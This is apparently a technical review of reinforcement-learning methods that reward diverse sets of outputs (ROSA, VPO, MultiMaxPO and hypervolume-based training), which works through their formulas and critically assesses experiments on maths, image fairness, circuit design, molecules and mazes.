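If reward function i has probability α_i, Proposition 4.2 in the ROSA paper gives the optimal shares:

p_i = 1 − (k − 1) × α_i^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ_j α_j^(−1/(n−1))

Here k is the number of answers that the policy keeps, and the sum runs over those answers. With only two reward functions, the formula reduces to

p₁/p₂ = (α₁/α₂)^(1/(n−1))

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio α₁/α₂ is 4. With two samples, the policy should also favour the first answer by 4 to 1, or shares of 0.80 and 0.20. With eight samples, the policy's ratio should fall to the seventh root of 4, about 1.22, or shares of roughly 0.55 and 0.45. Once a set contains the first answer, further copies add nothing, so the policy should give a larger share of draws to the less likely answer when the set is large.

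The table shows the expected reward of each policy when the user takes one answer, the best of two or the best of eight.

| Policy | Share of the first answer | One answer | Best of two | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Optimal for n = 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Optimal for n = 8 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

GX-Chen and colleagues' claim of diversity without any loss of expected reward holds when the reward functions are equally likely, but here the expected reward of one answer falls from 0.80 to 0.68 or 0.53. Hedging is worthwhile only if someone later learns which reward function is right and can choose among the answers. The developer should therefore set n close to the number of answers the user will actually compare.

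Small sets can also drop rare preferences. If three reward functions have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the optimal policy for two samples never gives the answer that the third function rewards. With eight samples, the optimal policy gives that answer with a probability of 19% on each sample.

### How ROSA relates to utility functions

In an appendix, GX-Chen and colleagues compare ROSA with the two standard ways of applying a utility function to a reward vector. Scoring each answer separately (ESR) cannot produce equal shares in the one-hot case. Each correct answer satisfies exactly one reward function, so a utility that treats the functions alike must give every correct answer the same score. Training therefore does not favour an even split.

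Applying a utility to the average rewards (SER) can make a mixed policy optimal. When every reward is 0 or 1, ROSA's objective is a utility of this kind, because the average reward under function i is the probability p_i of satisfying it, and 1 − (1 − p_i)^n is concave in p_i. The two approaches differ for graded rewards, where the best of several scores depends on more than their average. In both cases, ROSA has the practical advantage of an unbiased gradient estimate, which is hard to get from a noisy average.

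### Independent draws and sequences

Chance limits how well independent answers can cover a set of trade-offs. Suppose three kinds of answer are equally likely to be needed, and the policy produces each with probability 1/3. Three independent draws have a 70% chance, 1 − (2/3)³, of including a given kind, but only a 22% chance of including all three. It takes eight draws to have at least a 95% chance of including a given kind. A model that writes its answers in sequence can cover all three kinds with three answers every time.

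Independent sampling can also change the best mix of answers. In the customer example, VPO's best pair, the accurate reply and the courteous one, scores 0.75. Two independent draws from a policy that splits its probability equally between those replies would be identical half the time, so they would average only 0.625. The best independent policy gives the balanced reply 41% of the time and each of the others 30%, averaging 0.647. The balanced reply helps because it does reasonably well whatever the other draw is.

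GX-Chen and colleagues point out that VPO's objective is a special case of ROSA's in which the reward functions are weighted sums with random weights, and say that their theory therefore helps to explain VPO. This is correct for how the two methods score a set, but ROSA's results about optimal policies apply less directly to VPO. Those results assume one-hot rewards and independent draws, whereas VPO's weighted sums overlap and its optimal policy can output the same set every time.

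That last difference favours ROSA when the user draws many samples, because further draws keep adding to the coverage.

Independent sampling is also simpler to run. The prompt needs no special format, the model need not be good at following instructions about lists, and it can generate all the answers in parallel. Sequential sampling puts all the answers in one output, which gets longer as the set grows. GX-Chen and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about whether sequential sampling helps current language models. Their paper did not test VPO, and ROSA is not among the baselines in VPO's main experiments, so neither paper shows which method does better on the same task.

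### ROSA's experiments

In one experiment, a small network reads a prompt of three whole numbers and writes five more. The first reward is +1 if all five have the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. The second reward is the first with its sign reversed.

The two rewards always average to zero, which gives ordinary policy-gradient training no learning signal. It performed no better than the untrained network, and adding a diversity bonus did not help. ROSA scores a set by its best answer under each reward. A set scores 1 if it has one matching and one opposite answer, 0.5 if it has one matching and one mixed answer, and 0 if it has only mixed answers. The trained policy satisfied a given reward about half the time with one sample and produced both types of answer as the number of samples grew. Because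 GX-Chen and colleagues built the task so that averaging had to fail, it demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often such conflicts occur.

Another experiment rewarded correct answers of different lengths. The team trained Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. Each of four equally likely reward functions gave 1 to a correct answer in its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training on the average reward gives no incentive to vary the length, because a correct answer earns 1/4 in any range. It produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA's policy produced correct answers in all four ranges, and its overall pass@k was no lower.

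The extra length is not always useful. The paper shows two answers to a question about simplifying (1+2i)6 − 3i, one with 196 characters and one with 4,245. The long one repeats a short calculation several times and adds general remarks about the uses of complex numbers. The policy learned to satisfy the length rewards, which did not depend on the quality of the explanation.

The most practical experiment deals with unreliable judges. Each MATH problem had eight judges, each giving a reward of 1 to answers that matched its own target. Six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, and the model was not told which. ROSA did better than ordinary training across these settings. Training with ROSA on the noisy judges also led to a higher pass@k than ordinary training on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high school students whose problems were not in the training data.

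GX-Chen and colleagues also compared ROSA with two cautious ways of combining the judges, but these were unlikely to work well on this task. One rewards an answer with the lowest of its eight scores, which is zero for every answer if any two judges have different targets. The other subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average. With three correct judges, a correct answer gets 0.375 − 0.484, or −0.109, while an answer that every judge rejects gets 0. With one correct judge, the correct answer scores even lower. The comparison with ordinary training is therefore better evidence for ROSA.

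### MultiMaxPO and image generation

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use the same approach to make image generators more varied. A user who asks for a picture of a dragon might like to see a red one, a green one and a blue one. The researchers call each such kind of image a mode and give it its own reward component. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores a set S of images by

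G(S) = Σ_d w_d × max over x in S of r_d(x)

where r_d(x) says how well image x represents mode d, and the weights w_d were all equal in the experiments. This is ReMax with one reward component drawn at random each time. VPO also uses weightings that combine components, so it can reward compromises. In the customer example, once the accurate and courteous replies are in the set, MultiMaxPO gives nothing for adding the balanced one, even if it improves to (0.9, 0.9).

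Consider three images with these scores:

| Image | Red | Green | Blue | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1, for red |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1, for green |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6, for blue |

Each image's scores add up to 1, so a method that summed them first would rate all the images equally. MultiMaxPO compares the images on one colour at a time. Image 3 gets the most credit because no other image in the set is nearly as blue.

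During training, the model generates more images than the set size k, and the algorithm averages each image's credit over many possible sets. It then subtracts a baseline, so an image that only repeats a common mode can get a negative advantage. It also rescales the advantages for each mode to a common size. This helps rare modes, but the update no longer follows the exact gradient of G.

The team first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on seven colour categories measured from the pixels. For each new prompt, they generated 12 images, took the best score for each colour and averaged the results. The base model scored 0.236, GRPO 0.227 and MultiMaxPO 0.370. Since a fixed formula measures the colours, the gain cannot come from exploiting a learned judge's errors.

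The main experiment concerns the perceived race and gender of people in generated images. The Fairness Score measures how evenly the images are spread over D categories:

F = 1 − Σ|p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

Here p_d is the share of all images in category d. F is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if every image falls in one category. The face classifier FairFace labelled 57% of the base model's images as showing White people and 3% as showing Black people. The base model's score was 0.494.

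The team trained on 1,080 neutral descriptions of a person and tested on 200 occupations, with 16 images for each. The table gives the scores for five perceived-race categories, as means and standard deviations over three training runs. CLIP, an image-and-text model, supplied the training reward. Training did not use FairFace or Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The count method is a version of GRPO that rewards images from categories that are rare in the group.

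| Evaluator | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with counts | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.423 | 0.450 ± 0.008 | 0.479 ± 0.008 | 0.659 ± 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.286 | 0.285 ± 0.007 | 0.385 ± 0.012 | 0.644 ± 0.015 |
| FairFace | 0.494 | 0.521 ± 0.007 | 0.561 ± 0.013 | 0.771 ± 0.013 |

The gains are large compared with the variation between runs, and they hold under both outside evaluators. Automatic measures of image quality did not fall. With ten categories that combined race and gender, MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score from 0.530 to 0.746.

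However, the Fairness Scores pool the images from all 200 occupations, so they can improve even if each occupation still gets a narrow range of people. The results for individual prompts are much weaker. All five race categories appeared in 19% of MultiMaxPO's batches of 16 images, compared with 9% for the base model and 15.5% for GRPO. If a generator picked categories uniformly, all five would appear in 86% of batches. With the ten combined categories, MultiMaxPO's batches contained 4.62 different categories on average, slightly fewer than GRPO's 4.73.

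The set size, k, also affects the scores. In single runs with five categories, the FairFace score rose from 0.517 with k = 1 to 0.773 with k = 5, then fell slightly to 0.759 with k = 13. The CLIP score kept rising, from 0.664 at k = 5 to 0.703 at k = 13, so the CLIP gains beyond k = 5 probably reflect quirks of the training reward. Onoda and colleagues set k to the number of modes, the smallest set size that can contain them all.

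The developer has to define the modes in advance and supply a score for each. Variety outside this list is not rewarded, and the list here has no category for Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people, or for non-binary gender. The method can reinforce only what the generator already produces at least occasionally. Results also depend on the training prompts. FLUX.1-dev, a second image generator, drew mostly women for the neutral training prompts and mostly men for the test occupations. Training on the neutral prompts did not improve its gender balance on the occupations, whereas training on other occupations raised the FairFace score from 0.705 to 0.795.

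## Can the size of the Pareto front itself be the reward?

VPO, ROSA and MultiMaxPO all score a set of answers under many weightings or reward functions, which the developer has to choose. Another option is to reward a set for how much of reward space it covers, known as its hypervolume. Researchers have long used hypervolume to grade multi-objective algorithms, and several methods now train models to increase it.

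### Measuring the covered area

With two reward components, each answer is a point on a plot. The developer picks a reference point, usually a poor result such as (0, 0), and draws a rectangle from there to each answer. The rectangle contains every pair of scores that the answer matches or beats. The hypervolume of a set of answers is the total area its rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three components, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

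For two answers with reward vectors r and s, measured from (0, 0), the formula is

HV = r₁r₂ + s₁s₂ − min(r₁, s₁) × min(r₂, s₂)

Suppose the accurate reply to a customer now scores a = (0.9, 0.3), the courteous reply scores b = (0.3, 0.9) and the balanced reply scores c = (0.55, 0.55). Replies a and b each cover an area of 0.27 and overlap by 0.09, so together they cover 0.45.

The hypervolume contribution of an answer is the area it adds to the area a set already covers. Reply c covers 0.3025 alone, but adding it to a and b raises the total from 0.45 to 0.5125, so its contribution is 0.0625. A copy or a dominated answer contributes nothing. The table compares hypervolume with VPO's reward, the best weighted sum averaged over random weightings.

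| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | VPO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| a, c | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| a, b | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| a, b, c | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Adding c, which is unsupported, increases hypervolume but not VPO's reward. The contrast is clearer for the original replies, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49). The first two are the only ones that weighted sums select, but they add nothing to hypervolume measured from the origin because their rectangles have no area. The balanced reply adds 0.24.

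The two rewards are nevertheless close relatives. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves that, for k components measured from the origin,

HV(S) = c_k × E_λ [ max over y in S of min over i of (r_i(y) / λ_i)^k ]

Here λ is a random direction with non-negative components, and c_k is a constant that depends only on k. For each direction, min(r_i / λ_i) is the distance from the reference point to the edge of an answer's box along that direction. Averaging over directions adds up the area like thin slices of a pie. VPO's reward has the same form, with a weighted sum in place of the minimum. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024) notes that every Pareto-optimal answer is the best under some score of this minimum type, as with Chebyshev scores. The answer must beat the reference point on every component, so (1, 0) does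 not qualify when the reference is the origin.

### Choosing the reference point

Moving the reference point changes which replies are valuable. Measured from (−1, −1), the replies (1, 0) and (0, 1) each contribute 0.51 to the hypervolume of the set of three, and the balanced reply still contributes 0.24. If the model can write only two replies, the best pair measured from the origin includes the balanced one. Once the reference point is below about (−0.47, −0.47), the best pair is the two extremes. A developer who switches from weightings to hypervolume therefore still states a preference by choosing the reference point.

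*Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025), which applies a version of GRPO to summaries, follows one convention by placing the reference point slightly below the nadir, the worst value of each component on the Pareto front. With a stricter reference point, a model can improve greatly on one reward and still have a hypervolume of zero. *APEX* (2026) uses the original model's scores as the reference point and measures image generators by the product of their improvements over them. Training one generator only to render text raised its text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its hypervolume was zero because its aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.32.

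Scaling is less of a problem for hypervolume than for weighted sums. Multiplying one component and its reference value by ten multiplies every hypervolume by ten, so the ranking of sets stays the same. A nonlinear rescaling, such as replacing a score with its logarithm, can change the ranking.

Hypervolume suits pass/fail tests poorly. If it is measured from the origin, a program that fails any test covers no volume, so the reward is 1 for a set with a perfect program and 0 for every other set. If it is measured from −1 on every test, a program that passes n tests covers a volume of 2^n, so failing one more test halves its volume.

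Calculating the hypervolume exactly also becomes slow as components are added. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations* reports that fast algorithms exist for up to three components, but the best known running time for k components grows roughly as the number of answers to the power k/2. Sampling random directions takes less computation, although the number of directions required by the known error bound doubles with each extra component.

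### Rewarding a whole group with one number

In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) trained a small policy to write prompts for a second language model. One task was to turn modern English into Shakespearean style while preserving the content and sounding positive. For each prompt, they sampled several outputs and used the group's hypervolume as the reward. They warn that this reward is unstable because one lucky output that scores high on every objective can dominate the group.

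They compared the hypervolume reward with a simpler one, the average product of the three scores. For a single output, the product is the hypervolume measured from the origin, and averaging it limits the effect of a lucky sample. Training on the plain average gave 19.6 for content and 79.3 for style. Hypervolume gave 25.4 and 67.9, and the product gave 34.6 and 57.8. On a translation task, hypervolume scored lower than the plain average on the product measure, 63.2 against 65.5. The comparison favours the product reward because the team picked each method's checkpoint by the product measure.

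In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) trained several output heads, five by default, on one shared language model. They maximised the hypervolume of the heads' average performance on a fixed set of existing answers. This gives users one policy per head, each with its own trade-off, but the training objective does not reward an individual answer for complementing another.

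### Designing circuits one at a time

Chip designers want low power, short delay and small area, and improving one often worsens another. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, trained models to write a series of circuits, each of which should extend the front formed by the earlier ones. A training step works as follows:

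1. The prompt contains a written specification, the circuits generated for it so far, and the power, delay and area of each. It asks for a Pareto-optimal circuit with different values.
2. The model writes eight candidates in Verilog, a language for describing hardware.
3. A simulator runs each candidate against a testbench, which checks that the circuit behaves as specified. A candidate that fails gets a reward of 0.
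4. For the candidates that pass, design tools convert the code into logic gates, lay them out, and estimate power, delay and area. The algorithm divides a known correct circuit's value by the candidate's, so a score of 2 for power means half the power.
5. A passing candidate gets a reward of 1 plus its hypervolume contribution to the circuits in the prompt, measured from the origin and capped at 3.
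6. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the model.

After each round of training, the algorithm rebuilds the dataset. For each example, it picks the candidate circuit with the highest contribution and appends it to the history of earlier circuits, which creates a new example. It drops examples whose history reaches five circuits and keeps at most 1,000 for each history length. It also puts back the original examples with no history, so the model learns to start a set as well as extend one.

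Suppose the history holds one circuit that scores (1, 1, 1), with a volume of 1. A new circuit with half the power, 25% more delay and the same area scores (2, 0.8, 1). Its volume is 1.6, of which 0.8 overlaps with the earlier circuit, so the two together cover 1.8, and that is the new circuit's reward. A copy of the earlier circuit gets 1, so copying is a safe fallback. A new design that would add 0.25 gets 1.25 if it passes the testbench, so it is worth attempting only if it has at least an 80% chance of passing.

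### Results on RTLLM v2

Takeshita and colleagues started from two models that could already write Verilog but had not been trained on power, delay or area. They tested on 45 of the 50 problems in RTLLM v2, a benchmark of circuit specifications, leaving out five for which verification or measurement failed. They ran 30 trials per problem, each producing ten circuits in sequence.

Their main measure, relative hypervolume, compares each trial's circuits with the best that any method found. For each problem, they pooled the circuits from all methods and trials, rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 within the pool, and kept the Pareto-optimal circuits as an archive. A trial's score is its hypervolume divided by the archive's. The reference point is almost at the pool's worst values, so the lowest-power circuit in the pool adds almost no hypervolume if it is also the slowest.

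| Starting model and training | After 1 circuit | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriReason-3B, no further training | 13.1% | 17.5% | 19.1% |
| Single circuits, product reward | 10.4% | 15.4% | 18.0% |
| Sequential, testbench reward | 15.5% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Sequential, product reward | 17.2% | 20.6% | 21.6% |
| Sequential, hypervolume contribution | 22.9% | 30.7% | 32.4% |
| CodeV-R1-Distil-7B, no further training | 23.1% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
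| Single circuits, product reward | 23.5% | 34.5% | 37.8% |
| Sequential, testbench reward | 28.4% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| Sequential, product reward | 27.7% | 31.2% | 32.0% |
| Sequential, hypervolume contribution | 26.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% |

After ten circuits, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with hypervolume scored 13.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model and 14.4 points higher than the model trained on single circuits. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the leads were 4.8 and 5.4 points. Every 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but the intervals are wide. The one for the 13.3-point gain runs from 2.1 to 24.8 points. The intervals cover variation between problems and trials, but not between training runs. Hypervolume training still ranked first at both model sizes when the archive was rebuilt without the circuits it had produced.

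The most informative baseline is the sequential product reward, which adds the product of the three scores to the reward for passing. That product is the volume a circuit covers alone, so this baseline differs from hypervolume contribution mainly in ignoring overlap with earlier circuits. Both methods trained on the same 78 problems, chosen because their circuits showed a conflict between area and delay, whereas the single-circuit method trained on 889. With the 7-billion-parameter model, hypervolume training was 1.0 point behind this baseline after one circuit and 11.2 ahead after ten, so its whole advantage came from later circuits. With the smaller model, it was already 5.7 points ahead after one circuit, when there was no overlap to avoid, and 10.8 ahead after ten.

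Part of the smaller model's gain may therefore come from writing more circuits that work. Takeshita and colleagues do not separately report functional correctness (the share of circuits that pass the testbench), so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from this and how much from greater variety.

The two sequential baselines could also earn the full reward again by copying circuits that had already passed, since the prompt shows them. They often produced only one distinct circuit in a trial. To check whether hypervolume training did more than prevent copying, the team added a repetition penalty to the sequential baseline. The penalty removed many duplicates, but the baseline still had a lower relative hypervolume and produced the best set less often. The penalty doesn't discourage new circuits that differ from the earlier ones but are dominated by them.

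### The untrained model catches up

In an appendix, Takeshita and colleagues pool the circuits from several trials before measuring hypervolume. With 30 trials, or 300 circuits per problem, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had roughly caught up with the hypervolume-trained one, while the other three methods remained behind. For the 3-billion-parameter models, they claim an advantage for hypervolume training only when they pool few trials.

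Training therefore makes good trade-offs faster to find, but there is little evidence that it lets the larger model find ones it couldn't reach before. The team compares this to pass@k, where base models also catch up as k grows. Speed matters in this field because synthesising and measuring one circuit can take minutes to hours.

Measurement also accounts for much of the method's computation. The smaller model trained for 15,000 steps with eight candidates per prompt, which implies at least 120,000 testbench runs, followed by synthesis and layout for every circuit that passed. After training, the model still needs the measurements of one circuit before it writes the next, whereas VPO's model can write all its answers before the evaluator scores any of them.

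### Choosing greedily or planning ahead

The circuit method rewards each circuit only for what it adds immediately, so it has the same weakness as greedy selection under VPO's reward. Of the three customer replies at the start of this section, the two chosen greedily cover 0.41, while the best pair covers 0.45. This gap disappears when all three can be chosen.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that hypervolume also has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies to it. That guarantee assumes the procedure finds the best addition at every step, but a language model can add only solutions it generates, and these may not include the best one.

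Zhang, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization*, trained a system called TAMO to plan further ahead when choosing which design to test next from a list of candidates. After each test, its reward is the hypervolume found so far as a fraction of the maximum possible. Training maximises the discounted sum of these rewards over the whole series of tests, so an early choice gets credit for useful discoveries it makes possible later.

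TAMO proposed designs 50 to 1,000 times faster than methods that fit a new statistical model for each problem. It matched or beat their results on several tasks but did worse on a laser-plasma problem. The experiments do not isolate the benefit of planning ahead. The reward requires the maximum hypervolume, which can be known for the artificial functions TAMO trained on but not for a new circuit specification.

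### Peptides and small molecules

Hypervolume can also be used to train a model whose samples are independent. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (Guevara, De Santi et al., 2026) maximises the expected hypervolume of n designs drawn separately from one generator. Its method, HVFT, draws 85 background sets of n − 1 designs from the current model and rewards a new design in proportion to the hypervolume it adds to those sets on average. After fine-tuning on this reward for a while, HVFT draws new background sets, because trade-offs that used to be rare may have become common.

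The team tested HVFT on peptides, short chains of amino acids, with five predicted properties such as solubility and binding to a target protein. It also trained a small-molecule generator on two or three properties. The table gives the average hypervolume of 100 random valid designs, with standard errors over three training runs. The middle column shows the strongest earlier fine-tuning method for each task.

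| Task | Original generator | Best earlier method | HVFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides, GLAST target | 2.78 ± 0.04 | 8.56 ± 0.86 | 11.67 ± 0.27 |
| Peptides, GLP-1R target | 3.01 ± 0.04 | 8.93 ± 0.98 | 11.23 ± 0.08 |
| Peptides, TfR target | 2.93 ± 0.04 | 7.63 ± 1.87 | 11.57 ± 0.16 |
| Molecules, two properties | 3.12 ± 0.01 | 3.34 ± 0.02 | 3.42 ± 0.01 |
| Molecules, three properties | 4.28 ± 0.02 | 4.34 ± 0.03 | 4.99 ± 0.05 |

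HVFT's gains on peptides are large. On the GLAST target, its diversity score, which measures structural differences between peptides, was 64.8, compared with 4.1 for the best earlier method. However, the same learned predictors supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the predictors' errors.

The two-property molecule results look closer partly because of the reference point. Both properties range from 0 to 1, but the team measured from (−1, −1), so a single molecule that scores 0.75 on each already covers an area of 3.06 out of a possible 4.

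A larger n did not always help. On the TfR peptides, raising n from 10 to 150 increased the hypervolume of 100 designs from 11.57 to 13.76, although results varied much more between runs. On the two-property molecules, raising n from 10 to 1,000 doubled structural diversity but lowered the hypervolume from 3.42 to 3.36. A few designs may be enough to cover a simple front, so further variety would add little.

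Guevara and colleagues prove that exact updates converge to the best distribution if a penalty keeps the generator close to the original. Their experiments dropped that penalty, which is hard to compute for these generators, and limited only the size of each update. With so few properties, the extra calculation added little training time. The three-property task took 7.2 hours, compared with 6.4 hours for the same underlying algorithm on a summed reward.

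## How much does Vector Policy Optimization gain over scalar training, and on which tasks?

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared VPO with scalar training on four tasks and on competitive programming. On all four tasks, VPO's best of 30 answers scored higher than GRPO's, by 0.027 to 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 1. VPO's lead over max@k, which also trains for the best of several answers, was smaller and disappeared on one task. GRPO usually did better when only one answer counted. In a maze game, the untrained model's best of 30 answers scored higher than any trained model's.

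### The four tasks

The models all come from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. For each task, the team trained a separate copy of the same starting model with each method, then drew 30 answers to every test prompt. GRPO and max@k gave 30 outputs of one answer each, while VPO gave ten outputs of three answers each.

| Task | Model | Reward components | Target weighting | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
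| Maze | Qwen3-4B | Reaching the exit, gold collected, diamonds collected, lava avoided | Equal | 100 mazes |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-1.7B | Four for citing the right paragraphs, one for the text of the answer | 1/7 for each citation, 3/7 for the text | 300 questions |
| EUREQA | Qwen3-8B | One for each of five hidden names | Equal | 682 puzzles |
| ToolRL | Qwen3-1.7B | Format, tool names, argument names, argument values | Equal | 80 requests |

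The score is best@k under the target weighting, w*. This should favour GRPO, which trained on exactly that weighting.

In MuSiQue, the model reads 20 paragraphs, cites the ones that support its answer and then answers the question. A EUREQA puzzle is a short narrative about a chain of six people, places or works. Only the last one is named, and the model has to work backwards to identify the other five. ToolRL tests whether a model can call software tools correctly, for example to check someone's library membership and log their visit. It gives partial credit for choosing the right tool but entering the wrong details.

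In these three tasks, a single answer can earn full marks on every component. The maze task has a conflict built in.

### Results where a perfect answer exists

The table gives the best score among 3, 5, 10 or 30 answers.

| Task | Training | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | None | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.373 | 0.423 |
| | GRPO | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.728 |
| | Max@k | 0.757 | 0.768 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
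| | VPO | 0.742 | 0.780 | 0.809 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | None | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| | GRPO | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.236 |
| | Max@k | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| | VPO | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | None | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.123 |
| | GRPO | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| | Max@k | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.954 |
| | VPO | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.952 |

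GRPO gains little from extra answers. On MuSiQue, going from 3 answers to 30 raises its best score by 0.017, compared with 0.090 for VPO. On all three tasks, the best of five VPO answers is at least as good as the best of 30 from GRPO, so VPO can match GRPO with a sixth as many answers to generate and check.

Max@k is a stronger baseline than GRPO. On MuSiQue, max@k alone achieves about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO with 30 answers, and it beats VPO with three. On EUREQA, it achieves almost none of the gain. On ToolRL, max@k and VPO are nearly equal with ten or more answers.

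On **MuSiQue**, most of VPO's advantage seems to come from the text of the answer. The best text score among the 30 answers averaged 0.447 for GRPO, 0.573 for max@k and 0.678 for VPO. Text has 3/7 of the weight in the total score, so the rise of 0.231 from GRPO to VPO accounts for about 0.099 of VPO's 0.104 lead. This calculation is rough, because the answer with the best text may not have the best total, but it suggests that VPO's model found the right paragraphs about as often as GRPO's and gained by trying several final answers. That variety is useful, but it is closer to making several guesses than to trading evidence against text.

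Surprisingly, VPO improved the text most, even though its random weightings give the text only a fifth of the weight on average.

**EUREQA.** All methods score low on these puzzles. GRPO's best of 30 answers gets 1.2 of the five names right on average (a score of 0.236), and VPO's gets 1.4 (0.279). With three answers, the two are practically tied. Of the 682 test puzzles, 156 overlap with the training data. All the trained models had the same data, so the overlap probably inflates their scores more than it distorts the comparison between them.

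On ToolRL, GRPO already scores 0.925, which leaves little room to improve. VPO scores 0.027 higher, equivalent to turning about two of the 80 requests from complete failures into complete successes. It scores 0.002 lower than max@k, a difference too small to be meaningful.

VPO's answers on this task were nonetheless much more varied than max@k's, with an average distance between reward vectors of 1.297 rather than 0.131, out of a possible 4. The extra variety did not change the best score, which fits the earlier point that VPO stops rewarding useful variety once a rollout contains a perfect answer.

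The untrained model scores low on ToolRL largely because it gets the format wrong. Correct format alone is worth 0.25, so an average best score of 0.123 implies that, for at least half the requests, none of the 30 answers had the right format. Every training method in the table fixes this, but that improvement is little evidence of better reasoning or tool choice.

### One training run per method

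Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and results can vary between runs from the same starting model. Additional experiments on MuSiQue give some idea of how much. Two further VPO models, trained with the same number of weightings, reached 0.847 and 0.860 with 30 answers, compared with 0.832 in the main run. A second GRPO model reached 0.767, compared with 0.728.

VPO's lead over GRPO holds across training runs, since the worst of the three VPO runs beat the better of the two GRPO runs by 0.065. Its lead over max@k is less certain, because it is 0.030, about the same as the difference between the best and worst VPO runs, and max@k was trained only once. Max@k's small lead at three answers is also uncertain, because one of the retrained VPO models scored 0.764 there, above max@k's 0.757.

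In a second pair of runs on EUREQA, GRPO scored 0.251 and VPO scored 0.285. VPO's lead shrank from 0.043 to 0.034.

### Maze, where the model has to choose

Each maze is a 9-by-9 grid with the start and exit in opposite corners. Three to five pieces of gold lie around a third corner, and three to five diamonds lie around the fourth. Three to five squares of lava lie towards the middle. The model reads the map as text and writes a list of moves.

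The step limit allows a detour to either treasure corner with at least seven steps to spare, but the team discarded every maze in which a route could visit both and still reach the exit in time. A route to the gold therefore misses most or all of the diamonds.

A route that fails to reach the exit scores zero on all four components. A route that reaches it scores 1 for finishing, and the other three components are the fractions of gold collected, diamonds collected and lava avoided. For example, a route that reaches the exit with four of five pieces of gold and no diamonds, without touching lava, scores (1, 0.8, 0, 1), or 0.7 under equal weights.

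Two simple strategies provide baselines for the maze results. Every maze has a safe route to the exit within the step limit, so a model that always took that route and ignored the treasure would score at least 0.5. A model that reached the exit and also collected everything in one corner would score at least 0.75.

| Model | 3 routes | 5 routes | 10 routes | 30 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one route per output | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.596 | 0.714 |
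| Untrained, three routes per output | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.334 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| VPO | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

GRPO's score doesn't change between 3 routes and 30, because its model writes routes with practically the same rewards every time. The score stays below 0.5, so GRPO does worse than a model that simply walks safely to the exit. VPO beats GRPO by 0.080 with 3 routes and 0.161 with 30, the largest gain on any of the four tasks. Max@k achieves much of that gain without a reward vector. It scores 0.526 with 3 routes, slightly ahead of VPO, then 0.552 with 5 and 0.568 with 10, both slightly behind.

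The size of the gain fits the theory that VPO helps most when the reward components conflict. But the maze task differs from the others in many other ways, and GRPO did unusually badly on it. A cleaner test would train both methods on the same mazes with a longer step limit, so that one route could collect everything.

### The untrained model wins with enough attempts

With ten routes, the untrained model matches VPO, and with 30 it scores much higher, at 0.714 against 0.593. The paper bolds the best score in each column but leaves untrained models out of that ranking, so VPO's 0.593 is in bold even though the untrained model outscored every trained one at 30 routes.

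The untrained model often fails, as its low score with three routes shows. But failures don't lower the final score if the user can discard them, and its successes are varied enough that the best of 30 routes often collects nearly everything from one corner. VPO's model is more reliable but soon produces few new routes. Going from 10 routes to 30 adds only 0.002 to its best score, which suggests that later rollouts mostly repeat earlier ones. VPO's objective permits this because it rewards variety within a rollout but not between rollouts.

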